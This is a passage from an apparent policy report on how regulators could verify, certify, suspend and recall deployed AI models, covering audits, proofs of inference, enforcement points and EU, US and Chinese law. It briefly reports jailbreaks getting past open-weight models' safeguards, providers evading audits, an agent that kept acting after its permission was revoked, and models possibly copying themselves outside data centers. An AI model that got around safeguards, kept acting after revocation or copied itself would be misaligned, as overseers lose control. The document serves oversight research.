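Outsiders can also check for a swap without the operator's help by sending a service ordinary questions and comparing its answers with those of the model it claims to run. This costs little more than the service's usual fees and, for an open-weight model, a machine to run a reference copy.

A provider can make a swap hard to detect by using the substitute model for only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed for this case. The auditor, who must have the genuine model's weights, calculates how likely that model would have been to write each answer and checks whether too many are unlikely. Honest providers run the same model in different ways, so the test is designed to flag any honest service at most 10% of the time. That rate is still high for a regulator, which could expect up to 20 false alarms from testing 200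 honest services. A positive result should therefore lead to an investigation rather than immediate revocation.

The tests are better at detecting that a service has swapped models than at measuring how many answers it has replaced. When *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tried its method on services that had replaced every answer, the average estimate was 53%. When a service had only changed how random the genuine model's answers were, the estimate was 4%.

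*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also spot an auditor's unusual questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors therefore need questions that resemble ordinary users' questions.

Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no reference copy. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify them from the reasoning summaries that a service shows its users. A regulator could instead record a model's answers when granting the authorization and compare them with later ones. For Fable 5, the regulator would have to account for the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers whenever the cybersecurity filter triggers. If the test covered only Fable 5's weights, the regulator could mistake this safeguard for fraud.

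### Proving where an answer came from

Cryptographic proofs of inference offer much stronger evidence. A developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and later supplies a proof that the committed model produced a particular answer. The checker doesn't need to see the weights or trust the developer's hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules that limit the pace of AI development.

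Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, works on an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor needs about 17 seconds to check it. Per chip, proving was about 72 times slower than running the model, and 94 times slower under the heaviest load.

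At the lower figure, a company that proved every answer would need about 72 extra chips for each one serving customers. If a regulator asked for proofs of only one answer in a thousand, the company would need about 7% more chips. The regulator would have to choose the answers at random after the company had sent them, so that the company couldn't run the authorized model only when it expected a check.

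The overhead has fallen quickly. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) still described it as prohibitive. *Sable* (2026), which presents a rival system, calculates that zkLLM, a 2024 design, took 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, compared with 0.56 for FlashProve. Faster chips account for some of that 54-fold improvement. *Sable*'s own proofs don't keep the weights secret, so for now they suit open-weight models better.

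*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computation needed much further by checking only some of the calculations. On a model with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof. The lighter method recorded its commitment to the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds. However, its proof must include some of the weights, which the developer of a closed model may not want to reveal.

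Another problem with FlashProve, according to Song, is that it proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial services use faster arithmetic that rounds differently. The difference in rounding occasionally changes a word, and an honest company then can't prove the answer it gave. Song's alternative leaves the service as it is and checks random pieces of the calculation, allowing for small rounding errors. If a share σ of the work is wrong, *k* random checks miss all of it with probability (1 − σ)^*k*. With half the work wrong, ten checks would miss it about one time in a thousand.

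Song's default settings use 315 checks and guarantee detection only when at least half the work in some category is wrong, so a provider could skip just under half and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 checks and 6.6 times the computing resources. In one of Song's tests, the proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds, with fewer checks than the default.

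A commitment that covered only the weights Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share would not show which of the two a customer had received. Song's commitment also includes the operator's hidden instructions, but the first version leaves out separate safety classifiers. A developer could commit to each classifier as a separate model. The proof would then also have to show that the service had run the classifier and followed its output.

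### A certificate for each deployment

Saparning's January 2026 proposal tries to combine these pieces in one certificate. Each certificate authorizes a deployment in one jurisdiction. A deployment consists of the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people overseeing it, the controls for shutting it down and its intended use. A hospital that used the same model to sort emergency patients and to draft letters would need a separate certificate for each use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would also need separate certificates.

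An assessor scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on each of five measures: risk, alignment (how well it follows human goals and rules), effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. By default, every score must reach a threshold set by the regulator, so a strong score on one measure can't make up for a weak one on another. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the threshold, so a control score of 80 with a margin of 8 points would fail a threshold of 75.

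Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system should score higher. But the formula approves a system only if its risk score is high enough, and the paper doesn't explain why. A regulator that followed it literally would reject the safest systems. The score for effects on third parties has the same problem. Reversing both scales would fix this.

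The issuer signs a certificate that contains an identifier for the deployment, its permitted scope, the version of the rules, the decision with any conditions, an expiry date and a revocation status. It also contains the hash of an "audit package" that holds the test results and a list of the evidence. Nobody can later replace that evidence without changing the hash. But Saparning doesn't explain how to derive the deployment's identifier from a running system. A hospital's computer could confirm that a certificate was genuine but not that it described the model in use. Attestation could confirm this if the certificate listed the approved measurements.

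The issuer can revoke or suspend a certificate after a serious incident, when evidence proves false, when the system changes beyond its approved scope or when the regulator raises its thresholds. It announces the revocation or suspension through public logs and an online query service. As with a web certificate, the signed document would not change, so customers would have to check its current status. Saparning doesn't specify whether their software should accept or reject the certificate when it gets no answer. The proposal would also let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each end an authorization, but has no rule for when they disagree.

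Saparning sets out a timetable that begins with insurers in 2026 and 2027, but describes no working software, pilot or test. A sensible first trial would have two assessors score the same deployment independently. If one gave it 80 for control and the other 60, passing a threshold of 75 would depend mostly on which assessor the developer had hired.

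## Who could refuse to run an unauthorized model

Even a precise authorization has no effect unless someone refuses to run models that lack one. On the web, a handful of browser makers enforce certificates for billions of people. A browser runs on the user's device, so it can block any website, whichever CA issued the certificate and whichever country the server is in. Refusing also costs the browser maker little, because the website and its CA lose most of the business.

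No software on a user's device refuses unauthorized AI models. A phone or laptop sends a request to a server and has no way to check which model produced the answer. Someone closer to the model would have to refuse. The candidates are the developer, cloud platforms, sites that host model files, app stores, large customers and chipmakers.

### Developers and cloud platforms

Refusing is easiest for the developer of a hosted model. Its software already reads the model's name in every request, so it can return an error for a revoked model, as Anthropic's service does for retired ones. This would block everyone who buys access directly from the developer, in any country, but not the developer's own staff or anyone running a copy elsewhere.

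The developer also has the most to lose, since it would lose sales by shutting down its best model. But a regulator knows which company to fine, and the company can't plausibly claim it didn't know which model it was running.

Some cloud companies sell access to named models, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock, and can remove a model about as easily as its developer can. Cloud companies also rent out machines on which customers run whatever they like, and they can't readily see which model is running. They could demand attestation, or scan customers' files for hashes on a revoked list. Customers who pay for privacy would object to a scan, and changing one number in a model's weights would change its hash and evade the scan. Cloud companies would probably end up closing customers' accounts in response to tips.

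A platform that sells several rival models loses less by removing one, because many customers will switch to another on the same platform. But it may still wait to see whether its competitors act. Liability would give it a stronger reason to remove an unauthorized model. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. Under that rule, a host might well drop harmless models too, since one breach could cost the host more than it earns from any of them.

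### Hosting sites, app stores and large customers

A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face could check each upload's hash and declared parent model against a list of revoked models, and delete any matches. This would stop new downloads from that site, but not from others. It would also miss altered copies whose uploaders lie about the parent model.

Hugging Face would presumably obey a court order, but it has reasons not to act without one. Distributing open models is its business, and it used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach. Its CEO, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

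App stores review apps rather than models. If an app contains a small model that runs on the phone, the store could identify it by its hash. Most chatbot apps send requests to a server, though, and the app's maker can change the model there without submitting an update. The store would have to rely on what the maker declared and remove the app if that proved false. Even then, customers could use the same service through a website. Apple and Google already have a procedure for removing apps that break their rules. They also sell their own AI products, so a rival whose app they removed would suspect their motives.

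A large customer, such as a bank, can require its suppliers to use only authorized models and can block other AI services on its network. Axios reports that the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office discussed an advisory that would discourage customers from using Chinese models.

A bank's ban on unauthorized models may not stop its own staff from using them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that most organizations now use AI agents that nobody approved, often without their directors' knowledge, but they offer no survey to support this. If it's roughly right, a customer's ban mostly affects employees who were already following the rules. The bank does have a reason to look for unapproved tools, because it may be liable for harm from those it should have known about.

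### Chips

Of these controls, only a chip that stops working without a fresh license could also stop a thief from running a stolen copy, because every model needs hardware. The chip industry is also concentrated, like the browser market. O'Gara and colleagues point to Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in manufacturing equipment. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centers were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules could cover them without affecting ordinary electronics.

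Chipmakers' customers won't want a product that somebody else can turn off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two reasons why chipmakers might build one anyway. If governments could verify how companies used exported chips, they would have less reason to restrict exports, and chipmakers could sell to more countries. Chipmakers could also enforce their own terms, for instance against buyers who put cheap gaming chips into data centers. The export argument is weaker, since O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing any controls.

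The table compares all six enforcement points, though chip licensing is still only a proposal.

| Enforcement point | What it would check | How it would refuse | Whose use it covers | What it would miss | Operator's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Model named in the request | Return an error | Direct customers | Internal use, copies elsewhere | Loses its own sales, but is easy to penalize |
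| Cloud platform | Its own list of models; on rented machines, hashes or attestation | Remove the model or close an account | Its customers | Altered or hidden models on rented machines | Can sell a substitute, but fears losing customers to rivals |
| Model-hosting site | Hash and declared parent | Delete the files | New downloaders | Existing copies, other sites | Its business is open distribution |
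| App store | The app and its maker's declaration | Remove the app | New installations | Websites, models switched on a server | Has a procedure, but may compete with the app |
| Large customer | Supplier's contract, network traffic | Cancel or block | Its own staff | Unapproved use | Fears liability, but may depend on the model |
| Chip | License to run | Halt | Anyone using that chip | Older chips and other makers' chips | Might gain exports, but buyers dislike it |

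Of the points in the table, only the chip works without knowing who the user is, as a browser does, but it can't yet tell one model from another. The developer and the cloud platform can tell models apart, but they earn money from the models they would have to refuse to run.

### The argument from concentration

There is still a good case that AI authorizations should be easier to revoke than web certificates. It has three premises:

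1. A hosted model runs in only a few places.
2. The authority knows who operates them.
3. Those operators can stop the service without any user having to check anything.

If all three are true, a regulator needs to reach a few companies rather than billions of browsers, and a thief can no longer get around a revocation by blocking the status check, because the user's device makes no check. Once every operator has switched off a hosted model, almost no customers should still be able to use it. By comparison, 79% of browsers in APNIC's test accepted a revoked certificate.

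"A few places" can still mean several companies that stop serving the model at different times. Suppose a developer serves 60% of a model's use and stops within an hour, one cloud platform serves 30% and stops within six hours, and another serves 10% and takes three days. The average delay, weighted by use, is 9.6 hours, but someone who wants the model for an attack will move to the slowest platform and have three days. The authority should set one deadline for every platform and judge the result by when the last one complies.

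Computing power is concentrated too, at least by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This gives the US government legal reach over most of the hardware. But offering a single model takes only a small fraction of the world's computing power, so a service that moved abroad would still have enough.

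Knowing who runs a model isn't enough to stop it when the operator is abroad. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, is publicly known to run the Kimi models, but a US order to Moonshot would have little force in China. The US government could act against American customers and hosts instead. Axios reports that the Commerce Department weighed adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off US access without a license. That would keep people from unknowingly using an unauthorized model, but it wouldn't stop a foreign attacker from using it against them.

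With stolen weights, the authority may not know who the operator is. The thief has no reason to announce the theft, and if the developer shuts down its own copies, the stolen one still works. Large models are harder to run, which gives some protection. Moonshot's Kimi site describes its newest model as "3T-class", which presumably means about three trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, so just holding them would take at least 19 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hobbyist can't easily run that at home, but a criminal group could rent the machines under a false name. Blycha and colleagues, citing October 2026 research by Anthropic, add that models may soon be able to copy themselves without a data center. The owners of the machines running those copies might not know they were operators.

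Internal use is a problem for the third premise. The developer can stop its own staff from using a model, but outsiders can't see whether it has. Internal use may also begin long before public release, which is when a deployment authorization would normally start. An authority that wanted to cover internal use would have to say so in the order and then send inspectors or require attestation.

The argument is therefore strong when the developer has kept the model's weights secure and all of the model's operators are within the authority's reach. Both conditions are probably met for most customers of the leading US models. But a developer can publish the weights in an afternoon, and the argument would then no longer hold for that model.

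### Copies that nobody can recall

Recalling an open-weight model would require identifying everyone who has a copy and making each of them delete it, even from machines with no internet connection. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists other abilities that developers permanently lose when they release a model's weights, including monitoring use, banning users and repairing safeguards as people find weaknesses in them.

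AISI also sees a benefit in the provider being unable to change or withdraw the model. This would help the hospital that spent months testing one model, since no order could interrupt its work. The attacker would have the same protection, and no open release can be designed to give it to the hospital alone.

Removing the files from a hosting site still does some good. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi, so most will use it through a company that hosts it, and an authority can often identify that company. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other organizations meet some of that demand. If those organizations respect a revocation, ordinary use will fall sharply even though copies of the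 weights remain.

Attackers will be overrepresented among those who keep using the model. Suppose 10,000 organizations hold a copy and 1% want it for attacks. If 95% of the honest ones delete it and none of the attackers do, the number of copies falls by about 94%, to 595, but all 100 attackers still have theirs. Counting deleted copies would greatly overstate the recall's effectiveness.

Those attackers might be able to use GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to build exploits. Epoch AI found that it could build working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards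 on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so they have an interest in the comparison. But AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

The useful time to refuse to run a model is before its developer releases the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot offered the model through its own service on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4. Moonshot hosted the model during those 12 days and could have withdrawn it completely. An outside body with access could have tested it in that time, though 12 days is short for finding an unexpected capability.

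According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot did take one precaution by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. The model still had considerable hacking skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks built for testing attacks, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

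US policy offers no way to reverse the release of an open model. The government's voluntary review framework covers closed models, and Axios reports that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models already released.

### How long a revocation protects

The spread of open-weight models also limits what an authority gains by revoking a closed one. If an attacker can download an equally capable model, taking the closed one offline no longer denies the attacker much. Let *G* be the time between the first closed model with some dangerous ability and the first open-weight model that matches it, and let *A* be the time that has already passed when the authority revokes. Then

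protection against misuse = max(0, *G* − *A*)

If *G* is 150 days, revoking on day 3 gains 147 days, revoking on day 120 gains 30, and revoking after day 150 gains nothing.

Estimates of the lag differ, partly because they measure different abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of model ability. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date.

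*G* should use the figure at release, which is 64 days for Kimi. Even that favors the authority, because anyone Moonshot accepted as a customer could use Kimi K3.1 Pro from October 23, only 52 days after Fable 5.1. Kimi's release may have been unusually quick. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. *G* can also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily.

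The lag in hacking ability matters more for a revocation like the one in June, and it seems to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts it at six to seven months. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that estimate but warn that some come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171.

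Fasano and colleagues imply a shorter lag, since they treat GLM-5.3 as having the same kind of ability as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 scores 160 and Mythos Preview scores 165. Epoch's figure is somewhat longer than the lag at release because Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for about a month. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and in December it said the gap had broadly held.

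Anthropic released Mythos 5, the clearest example here, on June 9, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days later. If AISI's three test networks are a fair guide to hacking ability, permanently revoking Mythos 5 in its first week would have kept that level of ability from attackers for a little under five months.

Defenders can use those months to find and repair weaknesses. The delay could also be longer than the measured lag, because withdrawing a closed model early would leave less output for other developers to copy. US officials complain that Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones.

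The formula applies only to misuse of an ability that other models will eventually have. If an authority revokes a model because it recommends wrong doses to hospitals, the hospitals stop receiving those errors for as long as the revocation lasts, even if an equally capable open-weight model exists.

### When a revocation is complete

Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools such as file stores, databases and payment systems. An agent's permissions can survive after someone has revoked them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

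1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a signed notice.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving server verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway, the software that lets agents use a tool, starts refusing and sends back a receipt.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a stated period afterwards.

They count a revocation as complete only if the first stage has happened and every gateway has passed the last two. The first four stages can't show whether a revocation is complete, because they look the same whether the gateways have begun refusing to run the model or are still using an old permission held in memory.

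To demonstrate this, they set up 16 machines on Amazon's cloud, including eight gateways and two receiving servers that each passed notices to four of the gateways. They revoked an agent's permission and sent 225 tool requests. When everything worked, the gateways refused them all. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiving server and its gateways. That server still acknowledged and stored the notice, but its four gateways let through all 112 requests that reached them, and each request wrote a file or a database record. This happened in all 30 trials and in 30 more on a second set of machines. After the researchers removed the block, the gateways refused every request.

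The share of requests that got through, 49.78%, follows from how the requests were divided between the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often real systems fail this way. But in real systems too, an issuer could receive every acknowledgment it asked for while half of its gateways were still open.

Another test used a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, which chose its next step after each result. The researchers revoked its permission after its first tool request. When the revocation notice was delivered, the agent made 31 more requests across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When delivery was blocked, it made 344 more requests, all of which went through, and 145 of them changed files or databases. The agent rarely finished its tasks correctly in any condition, so these numbers are a poor guide to how an agent doing useful work would behave. They suggest that one missed notice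 can lead to many unauthorized actions, because an agent keeps going if nothing refuses its requests.

Even a gateway that has received the notice may not catch work that began earlier. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can outlast a stop order: credentials the agent passed on, subtasks it gave to other agents, messages in queues, scheduled jobs, and reservations with outside companies. Checking each system separately can miss some of these. One company may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives, so both reports are true even though the work is continuing.

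Their remedy combines a cut, which prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under the old authority, with a fence at each place where an action would take effect. They tested it in 17 small cases on a local computer, using harmless records in place of real actions. In the cases that compared the methods, the program had scheduled an action before the stop order arrived. When the researchers only cancelled the task, the program acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still went through in both cases. A cut alone also let it through. A cut and a fence together blocked it in both cases. The fence also held in two further cases, after a restart and against a program working from out-of-date records. The tests involved no outside company's systems, so they support the logic of the design more than its practicality.

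The design avoids stopping work that is still authorized. If two customers share an agent and one loses its authorization, the agent can continue the other's work as long as it explicitly switches to that customer's permission. The design also has an "indeterminate" verdict for cases where a system can't supply the evidence, and it never counts a timeout as success.

Both papers are about an agent's permission to use tools, which is narrower than a model's authorization to run. Switching off a hosted model stops it from choosing new actions, but a payment it has already scheduled will still go out, and a subtask it gave to another company's model will continue. If the customer's software automatically switches to a substitute model, the substitute may use the old credentials to finish the job. A revocation order for a model used in agents should therefore specify whether it covers only the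 model or also the work the model has started.

Stopping everything at once isn't always safer. If an agent stops after moving half of a hospital's records to a new system, the records are left split between two systems. For work like that, the operator could block new tasks immediately and have a person decide whether to finish or reverse each task under way, with a short deadline so that unfinished tasks don't become an excuse to keep running the model.

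An authority could apply the six-stage test to a hosted model by listing every platform in advance, collecting a receipt from each, and sending trial requests for some days afterwards. It could then certify that those platforms had stopped, but not that there were no hidden copies. It couldn't draw up such a list for an open-weight model, so the verdict would stay "indeterminate" on Zhu and Wang's scale no matter how many hosts complied.

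## Legal powers to suspend or recall a model

A company that hosts a model loses money by switching it off, so an authority that wants it off usually needs the legal power to require this. The European Union has such a power, in a law written for AI. The United States has no equivalent, so in June 2026 the government used export controls instead. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would create a specific power.

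### The European Commission and general-purpose models

Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the European Commission may "request" that a provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The European Commission puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

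The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026. Amendments the EU adopted in July postponed other parts of the Act, but not these powers. They also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that its first tool is the "technical compliance dialogue", in which officials raise their concerns with the company. If that fails, the office can demand documents and test the model itself. It may then open a formal "structured dialogue" before requesting any measure. If the provider offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to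 how the EU settles competition cases.

This approach works better for a developer with poor documentation than for a model that has started helping attackers. The Commission could skip the optional structured dialogue, but Article 93 contains no emergency procedure or deadlines.

Article 93 also sets a looser test for a recall than for measures to reduce a risk, although a recall is harsher. The Commission may request risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a request for a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would probably still want strong evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. A provider could also dispute what recalling a model means, since the Act defines recall only for AI systems.

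### National authorities and certifiers in the EU

National regulators have a separate power over AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a regulator that finds such a system breaks the rules must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the regulator can ban the system from its national market. It must then inform the Commission and the other member states, which can object.

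Outside assessors certify some high-risk systems. If a certified system no longer meets the requirements, the assessor must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. The provider can appeal. This is the closest thing in EU law to a certificate authority revoking a web certificate, though no software checks the certificate's status as a browser would.

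For now, there are few occasions to use these national and certification powers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until those dates, regulators can act mainly against practices that the Act prohibits outright. Since December 2, 2026, the prohibited practices have included generating sexual images of people without their consent.

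### China's filing system

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing works much like an approval, because the regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed it. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, officials can order it to suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked.

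China's regulator does remove AI products. In June 2025 it announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 of them in the first stage of a campaign whose targets included services that had not filed and apps that make fake nude images. Most of these were presumably small apps and chatbots, so the figure is poor evidence of how China would treat a leading model that millions of people use.

### What US states can do

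California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028. The usual penalty is a fine, which in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation.

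None of the three laws centers on a power to take a model offline. A developer that reported a dangerous incident on time would have met its reporting duty even if it kept the model running. A court might order a company to file a missing report, but that is very different from an official deciding that a model is too dangerous to use.

### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order directed federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

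The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The public launch may come later, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it gives no one the power to withdraw a model after release. The Hoover Institution describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that the president withdrew.

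The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the framework could miss dangerous models. Developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

The administration finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. A White House official told Axios that some of the material was unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers.

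Some of the contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment, and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting on August 4 agreed to the arrangement.

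Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability would help developers train models to pass it. But the government could name the kinds of ability that trigger a review without publishing the test questions. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked this way for decades, with classified methods of assessment but public thresholds, such as processor speed.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

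OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, 2026, two weeks after the government's order against Anthropic. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

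The request delayed the public launch by 13 days. OpenAI didn't have to withdraw anything, and the partners could use the model in the meantime. This is a sensible way to limit a risk from a hosted model, because the developer can fix problems before millions of people depend on it. But the procedure was weak, because the government left the time limits vague and, according to De Mooy, published no criteria for choosing the organizations with early access.

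### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system. The government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Companies could in theory refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The center also worries that officials could show favoritism, for example by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election.

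The administration says participation is voluntary, and the order's wording supports this. No law prohibited OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, agrees that an executive order cannot by itself force companies to hand over their models. A mandatory system would probably need a new act of Congress, since US courts expect Congress to clearly authorize major new regulation.

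The framework is not legally a license, but a developer would be taking a large risk by ignoring it. The best evidence that it is voluntary would be a company refusing a request, releasing its model anyway and suffering no consequences. If the government instead found another way to punish the company, it would be hard to call the framework voluntary.

An informal permission may be harder to revoke than a license. A license normally has written conditions, and the law sets out how an agency can revoke it. OpenAI's "green light" had no published conditions, so outsiders could not tell what would violate it. If officials changed their minds about GPT-5.6, they would have to make another informal request or look for a legal power written for something else.

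### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US proposal for a power to suspend models is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The Secretary can act on the ground of an "imminent catastrophic risk" and doesn't have to wait for the harm to happen. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

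An emergency order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
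4. The provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
5. Before it ends, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

A developer that asked for a hearing on day 10 might not get a decision until day 40. The Secretary would then have five days to issue a final order. Together, the two orders could keep a model offline for 135 days before anyone had to make a new finding. The order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed.

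The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the provisional order expired after 45 days without a final order, a developer with no constitutional claim could never challenge it in court. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted less than three weeks, would have fitted within that period. The public might not have seen the order, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Congress would receive a copy of a provisional order within three days.

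The bill handles several identification problems well. An order can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, or depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. The Secretary could therefore suspend Fable 5 until Anthropic repaired its filter, while leaving Mythos 5 available to vetted partners. Unless the order specifies otherwise, it also covers copies that someone has compressed, merged or trained further, so changing one number in the weights would not get around it. It also covers later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

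Those provisions are less useful for open-weight models. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. That would probably include a cloud platform selling the model under a contract with the developer. Someone with no connection to these parties who has downloaded the weights wouldn't be bound, even though the order would cover their copy.

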